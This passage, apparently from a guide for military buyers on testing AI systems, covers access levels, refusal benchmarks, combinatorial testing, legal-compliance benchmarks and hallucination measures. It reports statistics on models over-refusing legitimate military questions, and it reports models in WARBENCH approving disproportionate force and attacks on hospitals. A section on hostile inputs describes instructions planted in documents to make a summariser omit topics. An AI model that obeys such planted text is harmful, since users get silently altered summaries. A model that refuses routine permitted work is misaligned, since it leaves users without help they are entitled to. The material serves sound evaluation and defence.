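With white-box access, the government has developed the model and its testers can see everything, including the training data, the code and the weights (the numbers inside the model that are set during training). With grey-box access, the buyer fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further on the buyer's own data. The testers can see that data but not what went into the original model. With black-box access, the buyer uses a finished model as it is and sees only inputs and outputs.

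Continuous testing lasts for the system's whole life. Periodic testing begins when the buyer starts fine-tuning and can be repeated with each new round. One-time testing is done only on the finished product, before the buyer accepts it.

The team illustrates the scheme with three invented purchases. The table adds what each buyer could and could not find out.

| Purchase | What the buyer can learn | What the buyer cannot learn |
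|---|---|---|
| White-box, continuous: a department builds software that finds people, organisations and the links between them in financial records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and which change to the model introduced a fault | How the model reached a particular answer, since even full access does not make its workings easy to read |
| Grey-box, periodic: a department fine-tunes another office's model to fill in internal documents, and retrains it every six months | Whether its own data caused an error, and whether retraining made results worse | What the original model trained on, and so whether its advertised scores were contaminated |
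| Black-box, one-time: an agency buys small drones for searching disaster sites, with a built-in language model that turns text messages into flight commands | Whether the drones follow typical messages correctly and quickly enough on the day of the test | Why a command failed, and whether the next delivery will behave the same way |

Some of the suggested tests are simple. The second department can submit the same employee report several times and check that the software extracts the same name and feedback each time. The drone buyer can add spelling mistakes to "make a left turn after 50 ft", try different dialects, and send "fly through the debris" to see whether the model rejects it or asks for clarification.

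The team worked from published literature and did not try the scheme on a real purchase. The three examples also leave out a very common arrangement, in which an armed force rents a commercial model over a network. The buyer then has black-box access but can send test questions every night. These tests will show that the model has changed, but not why.

Access can also differ within one stack. The port tool's language model may be closed while the contractor's search software is open to inspection, so buyers should settle access to each part separately.

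### A worked case: EdgeRunner AI and refusals

Vendors train commercial models to refuse some dangerous requests from the public. The same training can make a model refuse a soldier who has to clear a mine and asks how that type works. EdgeRunner AI argues that this is a serious fault in general-purpose models, and it sells military models that run on the user's own device. Its two papers on the subject list the company as every author's affiliation.

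For the refusal test, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The company asked for realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse. It put them to 31 public models and 3 military ones. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and if it found one, a second language model decided whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. These are some of the results:

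| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B, modified to refuse less | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

The results support the first half of the company's case. Many general models refused most of these questions, and the highest refusal rate was 98.2%. But the veterans chose questions likely to trigger refusals, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would refuse military requests in general. A model would rarely refuse a routine request, such as one for help drafting a memo about leave.

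EdgeRunner's own results give much less support to buying a military model instead of a public one. Its EdgeRunner 20B refused almost as often as the public model it was built from (96.7% against 97.0%). DeepSeek R1, also public, answered more questions than EdgeRunner Medium. The modified version of EdgeRunner 20B beat DeepSeek R1 by 2.8 percentage points, or about six questions. The company deserves credit for publishing these numbers.

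The modification raised the answer rate by 66.5 percentage points but lowered scores on the company's other military tests by 2% on average. A stronger version answered 93% of the veterans' questions, but its scores on the other tests fell by 14% on average, and by 4% to 28% depending on the subject. A model that answers nearly everything but is wrong more often may be worse for the user than one that sometimes refuses. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need models designed for military use from the start, without the training that causes these refusals. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the paper includes no test of such a model.

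Another weakness is that the scoring counted any response with none of the listed phrases as an answer, whether or not it was correct or useful. The company checked its choice of judging model by comparing three judges, which agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. However, the judges could share the same errors, and the paper leaves a direct comparison with human markers to future work.

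Refusal rates differ in two other military benchmarks. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4%. All the closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused those set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. A low refusal rate is no evidence that a model gives lawful advice. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, refused only 0.7% of the scenarios but scored 38.5% for compliance, against 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The violations included disproportionate force and attacks on protected sites.

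*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found almost no refusals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, refused questions in nine categories of military doctrine. Neither benchmark refutes EdgeRunner's results, because the questions and most of the models are different. But they do suggest that a refusal rate describes a particular model answering a particular set of questions, and that a buyer should be wary of any general figure for "commercial models".

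EdgeRunner's other main claim appears in the title of *EdgeRunner 20B: Military Task Parity with GPT-5 while Running on the Edge* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025). The company compared its model with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the 12 comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven. A "tie" means the difference was not statistically significant, which does not show that the models are equally good. For example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on 142 cyber questions at medium effort, but this counted as a tie because the uncertainty was so large. It lost clearly on questions for combat medics at high effort, with about 69% more errors.

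The company published only relative error rates, so a buyer cannot tell whether "39% more" errors means a rise from 2% to about 3% or from 20% to about 28%. The same kind of automated process produced three of the four test sets and the model's training data. Military experts checked these test questions, and the company removed close matches with the training data, but its model may still have had more exposure than GPT-5 to the questions' style and source documents. The test questions are secret for security reasons, but US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. A US buyer should request an audit, an option that allied buyers lack.

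The two papers together show why a buyer should test for more than one failure mode. The model that roughly matched GPT-5 on military knowledge in 2025 also refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions.

### A procedure for the buyer

The buyer should first restate the claim so that a test could prove it wrong. "Our model does not refuse military requests" does not specify which requests it covers or what counts as a refusal. For the port tool, a measurable version with invented figures might be: "Of 200 requests that analysts at this headquarters made last month, the stack gives a correct and usable answer to at least 190, and it declines all 20 additional requests to choose targets." Without the second half, a stack that refused nothing could pass.

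Testers next need a held-out test set of cases that neither the vendor nor the model has seen. The best source is the unit's own work from after the model's training data ends. For the port tool, testers could use last month's reports about ports where somebody later confirmed the number of launchers. Two specialists should answer each question separately before any model does. If they disagree, the question or the answer key may be faulty, as happened with many of the SWE-bench problems. The specialists should also list the acceptable ways to word each answer, so that the marking does not reject "three, possibly four" because the key has "3–4".

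When the vendor hosts the model, every test question goes to a computer that the vendor or its cloud supplier controls, so keeping the test set secret takes some care. The contract should forbid both companies to keep the questions or train on them, and testers should hold back part of the set for the final acceptance test.

Testers then run the exact version that users will get, with the same reasoning setting, standing instructions, document search, filters and hosting. It helps to reproduce the vendor's advertised score first. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to validate its own set-up before comparing models on that benchmark. If a buyer gets the advertised score with the vendor's settings but a much lower one with the contractor's, the settings are the likely cause.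 If the buyer can't reproduce the score at all, the vendor should explain why before the purchase goes further.

The result also needs a baseline, and the most useful one is how well people do the job now. Suppose the port tool counts launchers correctly in 90% of cases. That is an improvement if analysts with their present search software manage 80%, but worse if they manage 95%. Analysts with the tool and analysts without it should work on the same cases to the same deadline, and the time must include checking and correcting. The Pentagon's figure for time saved on spot reports would be much more informative if it came with the correction time and the number of errors in reports written using AI and in reports written without it.

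Most of these steps depend on the vendor's and contractor's cooperation, which is easiest to get before anyone signs. The contract should cover at least the following:

- Test access. The buyer may test the complete stack before acceptance and at any time afterwards, at a reasonable volume and with its own questions. Independent testers may do so on the buyer's behalf, and the buyer may share the results with other government users.
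- Version notice. The vendor announces every change to the model, its default settings or its filters, and keeps the old version running while the buyer repeats the tests. The contractor does the same for the standing instructions and the document search.
- Logs. For each request, the stack records the question, the retrieved passages, the model version and settings, the answer and any action by a filter. The buyer owns these records and can read them without asking the vendor.

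The notice period will be disputed. The Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time for long testing. A buyer can prepare by automating tests on the held-out set, so that it has the first results on a new version within a day and specialists can spend their time on the answers that have changed. Without notice of a new version, the buyer can still run a short set of questions every night, but it may discover a change only after analysts have worked with the new model for a day.

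## Building tests for edge cases

Most of the cases that a buyer takes from last month's work will be ordinary. A month of reports may include only one pair that contradict each other and no bad scans. Testers usually have to create such conditions to find out how a stack performs under them. They can do this systematically by listing the conditions that vary in use, deciding how extreme each one can become, and combining them.

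### Operating factors and their levels

An operating factor is a condition that varies while people use the system, such as the length of the input. Its levels are the settings that testers choose for it. Take another invented system, an intelligence summariser that turns a batch of incoming reports into a one-page summary for a headquarters. Its intended use covers reports in English and French. The hazard ranking guides the choice of factors, and these eight would suit many tools of this kind:

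| Factor | Easy level | Middle level | Hard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | All reports in English | A few reports in French | Most reports in French, with several spellings of each place name |
| Document quality | Typed text | Scans with some misread characters | Faint scans with missing lines |
| Age and agreement of sources | Current and consistent | One report out of date | Two current reports contradict each other |
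| Missing data | Nothing missing | Some reports lack a date or place | No report covers the main event |
| Jargon | Plain wording | Standard military abbreviations | One unit's own shorthand |
| Input length | 5 reports | 40 reports | 200 reports |
| Connection | Steady | Slow | Drops while the stack is working |
| Time pressure | Summary due in an hour | Due in 10 minutes | Due in 2 minutes |

The levels should come from records of real work where possible. If a typical batch has 5 reports, a busy day brings 40 and the largest batch of the past year had 200, then 5, 40 and 200 are good levels. A batch of 10,000 would test a use that nobody intends. Jargon has no natural scale, so a specialist has to judge what counts as hard. In their survey for government buyers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest further factors, including the number of people using the system at once, the hardware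 it runs on, and irrelevant or misleading text in the input. For a tool that fills in forms, they propose varying short text fields between 50 and 450 words and long ones between 1,000 and 2,000.

Testers also need to write down what the stack should do at each level. If the connection drops, the stack should tell the user that the summary is incomplete. If two reports contradict each other, it should give both versions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* (Freeman, Robert and Wojton, 2025) recommends testing whether a system can handle incomplete or noisy data and indicate its uncertainty instead of guessing.

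### Covering the combinations

Testing one factor at a time isn't enough, because some failures occur only when two conditions are present at once. Suppose a bad scan turns a 3 into an 8. This may do no harm if four other reports give the right number. But if another report wrongly gives the number as 8, the misread digit seems to confirm the error.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of factors. Four factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, and eight give 6,561. If a specialist needs two hours to assemble a batch and list what a good summary must contain, preparing one batch for each of the 81 combinations takes 162 hours.

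Combinatorial testing reduces the work of testing combinations of factors. Its popular pairwise form tests every level of each factor at least once with every level of each other factor. Research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004 suggests that this will find many faults. Most failures in conventional software involved only one or two factors, and nearly all involved six or fewer, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. NIST's example of a two-factor fault is one that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2.

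Nine tests of the summariser can cover every combination of levels for any two of four factors. Such a set is called a covering array.

| Test | Sources | Document quality | Jargon | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistent | Typed | Plain | 5 reports |
| 2 | Consistent | Misread characters | Standard abbreviations | 40 reports |
| 3 | Consistent | Missing lines | Unit shorthand | 200 reports |
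| 4 | One out of date | Typed | Standard abbreviations | 200 reports |
| 5 | One out of date | Misread characters | Unit shorthand | 5 reports |
| 6 | One out of date | Missing lines | Plain | 40 reports |
| 7 | Two contradict | Typed | Unit shorthand | 40 reports |
| 8 | Two contradict | Misread characters | Plain | 200 reports |
| 9 | Two contradict | Missing lines | Standard abbreviations | 5 reports |

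The table covers every combination of levels for each pair of factors. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 54. Each test covers six combinations, so the nine tests cover all 54 exactly once. At least nine tests are needed, because each test covers only one of the nine combinations of sources and document quality.

For test 8, a tester could assemble 200 plainly worded reports, add some misread characters, and include two reports that contradict each other about whether a bridge is open. The summary passes if it contains the facts on the specialist's list and mentions the contradiction. It is better to repeat each run and to build several batches for each row, since the stack might handle a bridge well and a ferry badly. The four factors not in the table stay at their easy levels, so they need their own tests.

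Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions. The four factors have 108 three-way combinations, and the nine tests cover only 36 of them. No test, for example, combines contradictory sources, missing lines and 200 reports. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise testing could find 50% to 97% of software faults. It also describes a medical device fault that needed four conditions at once, including that 31 days had elapsed. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. With only four factors, that means running all 81 possible tests.

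*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, points out that the method assumes most failures involve few factors. NIST's evidence for this assumption comes from conventional software, and the assumption may not hold for language models. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a large recent test of combined conditions, made 20 altered versions of the image and 20 of the wording for each of 1,500 questions, then ran all 400 combinations per question on four models. These models answer questions about images, so the paper's figures do not apply directly to a text summariser.

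Some questions passed all 40 tests that made a single change. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed at least one test that combined changes. In one case, a slight blur and a few misprinted letters were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from black to brown. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem. Wan and Wang re-ran the failures and about 90% recurred, which rules out chance as the main cause.

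Testing only the most severe conditions also missed failures. Between 11% and 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the most severe combinations failed in a milder one. With a limit of 25 tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, and starting with the most severe combinations found 65% to 68%. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. For a summariser, it makes sense to start with the nine pairwise tests, add the combination of all four hard levels, and then use the failures to choose further tests. A programme that keeps its records can reuse them when it tests the next model.

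Testers can also measure the coverage of cases they already have, using a method that NIST developed for test sets of any origin. They label each batch with its levels and count the pairs that appear. If 30 batches from real work contain 41 of the 54 pairs, coverage is 76%, and the testers only need to build batches for the other 13. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats the untested share as useful for estimating the remaining risk. However, 100% coverage shows only that every pair has appeared in a test, not that the cases were good or that the testers chose the right factors.

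### Rewordings that should not change the answer

Some tests work without an answer key. If an analyst asks "how many launchers have arrived since Monday?" and then "since Monday, how many launchers have come in?", the two answers should match. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Hyun and Babar (2025) treat it as a search problem, in which software looks for changes that confuse a language model. For the summariser, testers could also shuffle the reports, write the dates in another format or add an irrelevant report.

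Consistent answers alone are weak evidence that a system works, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. Testers should therefore also make changes to the input that ought to alter the answer, such as replacing "three launchers" with "five launchers" in the only report that mentions them.

The Pentagon's operational-test office helped fund a study of one kind of harmless change, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on eight school and university subjects. They used six of the 24 possible orders of four options, chosen so that any three options appeared in every possible order.

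In marketing, the model answered 88% of the original questions correctly but changed its answer to 21% of them under at least one new order. In algebra, it answered only 21% correctly and changed its answer to 98%. In the four subjects where the team also tried all 24 orders, testing with the six orders had found between 78% and 100% of the unstable questions. Some of the instability came from chance, because the model sometimes changed its answer even when the order stayed the same. Testers should therefore repeat both the original question and its variants.

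A rewording test is only valid if the meaning stays the same. Replacing "launchers" with "SAM systems", for example, can change the correct count, because one surface-to-air missile system can include several launchers. Wan and Wang's software left numbers, negations and question words unchanged, and two people then checked a sample of 300 altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning. Military synonyms need a similar check by someone who knows the subject.

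### Incidents, experts and generated cases

Combinations and rewordings only cover conditions that testers have thought of, but past incidents can reveal others. Useful records include a second analyst's corrections, user complaints and faults in the software that the new stack replaces. Testers can write several tests from one incident. For example, if an earlier tool counted the same convoy twice because two units reported it under different names, they can write new cases with other vehicles, places and names.

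Experts can contribute questions they know are hard. It helps to ask them for specific cases, such as one that a new colleague got wrong or one where the obvious reading of a report is mistaken. They should give the answer and explain why people miss it.

Language models can make writing test cases much faster. Freeman and colleagues expect them to draft tests, including edge cases, from a system's requirements and past defects. *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models*, an early trial by IBM researchers, found that models easily supplied the factors and values needed for common testing scenarios. Testing a military summariser is not a common scenario, so specialists would probably have to add some factors.

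Generated cases can also be too easy. In EdgeRunner AI's refusal tests, described earlier, one model refused the veterans' questions about three times as often as the generated ones, although the company had asked the veterans for questions likely to cause refusals. A generated answer key may be wrong, and a model that writes the tests may have the same blind spots as the model under test, especially if both come from the same vendor.

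Experts need to review generated test cases before anyone uses them. A reviewer should work out the answer from the documents before looking at the model's answer, then judge whether the situation could occur in real work. If reviewers reject 30 of the first 100 cases, the programme can't safely use the next 400 without review.

### Hostile inputs

An opponent may write some of the documents that an intelligence summariser reads, and could plant instructions in them meant to make the model do something its users did not ask for, such as leaving a topic out of the summary. This is a form of prompt injection. Testers should treat hostile inputs as a separate class of test, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly, and a failure that would be rare in ordinary use may become common.

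A simple test is to run the same batch with and without the planted text, then check whether the summary changed, whether the stack warned the user, and whether any connected software took an action. Testers also need harmless documents that resemble attacks, because military orders are full of instructions. The summariser has to report an order to "cease all reporting" without obeying it or blocking the document. Freeman and colleagues recommend making red teaming a standard part of testing AI.

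### ARMOR 2025: military rules as multiple-choice questions

Programmes can also borrow cases from published military benchmarks. *ARMOR 2025*, by a team at Virginia Tech, tests models on the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and the US military's ethics regulations. The team extracted individual rules from official texts, and models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each turned an equal share into three-option questions. Software removed near-duplicates, and people checked that the source text supported the correct option and ruled out the others.

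The result was 519 questions in 12 categories. The paper reports testing 21 models, but its results table lists 20. Their average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on clearly structured rules. They were also better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing considerations.

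Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. The team began with 545 questions and removed 21 duplicates, which should leave 524. The paper also reports that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, but counts only seven refusals by that model. These errors do not change the overall findings, but a buyer should ask for the data before relying on small differences between models.

The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, far below the rates in EdgeRunner's tests. One likely reason is that reviewers screened the questions for violent content to avoid triggering safety filters. Soldiers' real questions will often include such content. The benchmark also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so its refusal counts may include replies in the wrong format.

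Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options can help the model a great deal. One question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The wrong options are that any civilian deaths make the attack illegal and that civilians have no protection at all, so a reader who knows little law could find the right answer by choosing the moderate one. In all three examples the paper prints, the correct option is also the longest. Three examples prove little, but testers can check the whole set for this pattern by scoring a simple program that always picks the longest option. They can also run each question with its options in all six possible orders, which takes 3,114 runs for the full set.

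In real work, the model has to notice that a legal question exists and answer it without being given three options. The benchmark takes its rules of engagement from a Marine Corps training text, whereas real ones change from mission to mission. The team acknowledges that the questions do not cover extended planning, enemy deception or disrupted communications, and that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use. A low score is more informative, because a model that picks the wrong rule from a list of three is unlikely to apply the right one unprompted.

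### WARBENCH: written plans under bad conditions

*WARBENCH*, by researchers at universities in Hong Kong and Zhejiang, is closer to real work because the model has to write a plan. The team built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, using historical databases and cases from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A language model helped reconcile conflicting accounts. Human experts reviewed the scenarios, removed the names of countries and places, and added legal annotations. Checking each scenario took three to five hours. The team also discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but its more rigorous check for memorisation worked only on models with open weights.

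Three military-law experts turned legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers of nine models. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the verdicts of five candidate judge models matched those of human experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1% without them. This is good evidence for using checklists, although the sample is small. A further weakness is that the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, so they marked their own answers.

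Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for legal compliance, 92.0%, but still broke a rule in about one of every twelve situations where a legal limit applied. Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest score, 31.0%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%.

The team then tested planning with missing or contradictory information. It scored each plan from 0 to 1, based on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of friendly forces. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84. Its score fell to 0.74 when the team removed 40% of the sentences in each scenario and to 0.52 when it removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the information with conflicting reports lowered the score even more, to 0.48.

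Part of this fall is unavoidable, because no planner can allow for a hospital that the scenario no longer mentions. The models' behaviour is more worrying than the scores. They did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification when facts were missing. When two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. A summariser that did the same would fail tests 7, 8 and 9 in the table above.

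The team also ran three small models on a laptop to represent the limited hardware that forward units may have, and compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Model | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit | Average time per decision, 16-bit | Average time per decision, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31.2 seconds | 20.3 seconds |
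| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 28.5 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 26.8 seconds | 17.1 seconds |

Even after compression, the models met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of the scenarios. The team compressed only small models that already performed badly, so compression may not harm a large model as much. Still, the results show why testers need to run the compressed version that users will receive.

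A written plan can reveal errors that a multiple-choice answer would hide. In one scenario, rebels held a building beside a hospital, and the two shared a courtyard. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plan that discussed humanitarian law and banned tank fire at the building, but the plan also included orders for snipers to shoot fuel cans on vehicles in the courtyard. The same model might well have chosen the right rule from a list.

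WARBENCH is a scripted test. The model receives one long briefing and writes one plan, while a real staff would question the briefing, receive new reports and revise the plan over several hours. WARBENCH limits its claims to basic decision-making and legal compliance, and forbids using the benchmark for operational deployment. A defence programme can still copy the method by building scenarios from its own records and having its own lawyers write the checklists.

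### Sorting the failures and repairing them

When a system fails a test, testers should first check the test case itself, since a wrong answer key can make a good summary look bad. They should then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the summariser fails test 8, they can replace the scans with typed text and run it again. If it still fails, they can give the model only the two contradictory reports. If the model now answers correctly, the search or the length of the input probably caused the failure; otherwise, the cause is probably the model or its standing instructions.

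Suppose the nine tests, with ten batches each, produce 90 summaries, of which 14 fail. Two fail because their answer keys were faulty, seven leave out reports because the batch was too long, one loses its last line in the interface, and four give only one side of a contradiction. The omissions are the largest group but may not be the most urgent, because the analyst knows that something is missing if the screen shows "150 of 200 reports read". Nothing warns the analyst that a summary is one-sided, and such a summary could send a convoy to a closed bridge, so the contractor should repair that fault first.

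How severe an error is depends on its possible consequences and on whether the user would notice it in time, and a total score doesn't show either. In WARBENCH, the violations by closed commercial models were generally subtle, such as an occasional misjudgement of whether an attack was proportionate, while the small models often approved attacks on hospitals without recognising that hospitals are protected. The compliance score counts each of these as one violation.

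The cause of a failure also determines who can fix it. A contractor can correct the search or the interface, but a customer that rents a model usually can't retrain it. The customer can ask the contractor to change the standing instructions or add a separate check, or it can forbid that use. WARBENCH suggests telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends a plan. It found that turning on the reasoning modes of five models raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, but it did not test the suggested instruction, so a programme would have to do that before using it.

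A repair can make the failed cases pass without removing the fault. For example, the contractor might add the instruction "if reports disagree about whether a bridge is open, give both versions". The bridge case would then pass, but the system would still produce a one-sided summary when reports disagree about a ferry. This can happen without any intent to cheat if the contractor sees only a list of failed items. Testers should describe the fault as well as the failed case, then check the repair with new cases that test for the same fault with different content and that the contractor has not seen.

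The old failures are still useful as regression tests, which show whether a later change has brought a fault back. But once a contractor has worked on those cases, a good score on them is weak evidence of how the system will handle unfamiliar ones. ARMOR 2025 proposes using its 519 questions both to screen models before purchase and to train guardrails that detect violations of the rules. A buyer can't use the same questions for both purposes. A guardrail trained on them would probably answer them well, so the buyer would need new questions to find out whether it had learned the rules.

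## Measuring hallucination

Some of the failures that testers sort this way will be hallucinations, which are hard to notice and may spread when other people repeat them. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report that a chatbot's false account of a ship's cargo entered a US intelligence report in spring 2026. A single "hallucination rate" doesn't help a buyer much, because it can cover three different errors.

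### Three errors under one name

Suppose an analyst asks the port tool how many launchers have arrived since Monday.

- The tool makes a false statement about the world. Three launchers have arrived, but it answers "five".
- The tool makes a statement that the supplied documents do not support. It correctly answers "three" but adds that they came by rail, when no report mentions how they came. The addition may happen to be true.
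- The tool invents an answer where "not known" was right. No report covers the port since Monday, but it answers "two".

One sentence can contain more than one of these errors, but each needs its own test. Testers can find unsupported statements using only the documents, but they need someone who knows the facts to find false ones. To find invented answers, they need to ask questions they know the documents can't answer.

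An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a report counts four launchers and one of them is an inflatable decoy, the answer "four" matches the report but is wrong. Conversely, *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is correct but unfaithful to the document. Such an answer would be a fault in the port tool, which is instructed to answer only from the reports, because the model's memory may be out of date on the next question.

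Researchers define hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues count only output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. If a model's training ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they call the answer outdated but not hallucinated. The University of Hong Kong's business school counts any conflict with real-world facts. It also counts ignored instructions and formatting errors, under a separate category called faithfulness. Two testers could therefore report very different rates for the same answers, so a buyer should ask which errors a vendor's figure includes.

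### Four measures for a tool that reads documents

Testers of retrieval-augmented generation often use four measures. They divide an answer into claims (single, checkable statements) and compare them with the retrieved passages (the "context") and a reference answer.

For the earlier launcher question, a specialist who has read every report writes a reference answer with four claims: three launchers arrived on Tuesday, they came by ship, a fourth arrived on Thursday, and it came by road. The search returns five passages. One reports the three launchers, one reports the ship, two are about the southern port and one is about fuel. The search misses the report from Thursday. The tool answers: "Three launchers arrived on Tuesday. They came by ship. Their crews came with them." No report mentions the crews.

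| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Context recall | Reference claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all reference claims | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Faithfulness | Answer claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all answer claims | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Answer correctness | Correct claims ÷ (correct claims + half the sum of wrong and missing claims) | 2 ÷ (2 + ½ × (1 + 2)) = 0.57 |

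For answer correctness, the claim about crews counts as wrong because the reference answer does not support it, and the two claims about the fourth launcher count as missing.

The analyst asked for a count and got three instead of four. This is the most serious problem, but none of these numbers shows it because the formulas give the count the same weight as the means of transport. Testers should mark the claim that the decision depends on as right or wrong, separately from these scores.

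Two tools may also use the same name for different calculations. A common version of context precision averages the precision at each position where a relevant passage appears, which gives more weight to relevant passages near the top of the list. The score is 1.00 if the two relevant passages come first and second, but about 0.33 if they come fourth and fifth. A test report should therefore include the formulas for its metrics.

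Together, the measures help testers find the part of the stack at fault:

| Pattern | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Low context recall, high faithfulness | The search or its index, because the model kept to what it received |
| High context recall, low context precision | The ranking of passages and the number that the search returns |
| High context recall, low faithfulness | The model or its standing instructions |
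| High context recall, high faithfulness, low correctness | The documents, the reference answer, or facts that the model left out |

The launcher example has two faults, which a tester can separate by adding the Thursday report by hand and running the question again. If the tool now counts four launchers but still mentions the crews, the search caused the wrong count and the model caused the error about the crews. Changing the model would not have recovered the missing report.

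Commercial testers already measure parts of a stack in this way. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 generative AI applications, nearly all of them already in use. The metrics for one application, an investment research assistant, included the accuracy of its search layer. The foundation recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs. It did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of which methods testers use, but not of how well those methods work.

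### Marking by experts and by a second model

Somebody has to decide whether a passage supports a claim. For important uses, two specialists should separately mark each claim as supported by, contradicted by or absent from the passages, and then discuss their disagreements. If 500 summaries contain ten claims each and a claim takes one minute to check, each specialist needs about 83 hours to mark them all.

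Some cheaper methods do not measure hallucination. Researchers at Chinese institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences found that existing models hallucinated too severely for military open-source intelligence work (张, 李 and colleagues, 2024, *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知*). They trained their own model, ChatBIT, on about 100,000 dialogue records and compared it with another model using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference text. If the reference is "Three launchers arrived at the northern port on Tuesday", an answer that changes "Three" to "Eight" is wrong but still matches eight of the nine words. ChatBIT scored higher on every measure, but this does not show that it hallucinates less.

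Simple software can check some facts directly. In the Singapore pilot, the test of an anti-money-laundering assistant checked whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct. A similar program for the port tool could flag every number that appears in an answer but in none of the retrieved passages. It would catch a "six" that the model produced by adding two reports of three, but would miss a "three" taken from a passage about the wrong port.

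Testers often use a second language model as a judge where such rules aren't enough. Human review and model judges were the two most common methods in the pilot, and the foundation advises checking the model judges against human experts. A written checklist also helps, as it did in WARBENCH.

A judge's raw count needs correcting for its mistakes. Suppose it flags 12% of answers as wrong. Experts have marked a sample of the same kind of answers and found that the judge catches 90% of true errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. The flags are therefore a mixture of real errors and false alarms. If e is the true error rate, then:

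0.12 = 0.90 × e + 0.05 × (1 − e)

e = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.082

The corrected error rate is about 8.2%, or about 82 wrong answers in 1,000. The judge catches 74 of these and misses 8. It also flags 46 of the 918 sound answers, for a total of 120 flags. The correction adjusts the error rate for these mistakes but does not identify which flags are false. If a programme used this judge to screen live answers, 38% of the warnings would be false.

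The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The corrected error rate rises to 11.4% if the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound answers instead of 5%, and falls to 4.9% if it wrongly flags 8%. Both of the judge's rates are estimated from a sample, so the corrected figure has a wider margin of error than the raw one. If the judge flags fewer than 5% of all answers, the formula gives a negative number, which suggests that the estimated false-alarm rate is too high for these answers.

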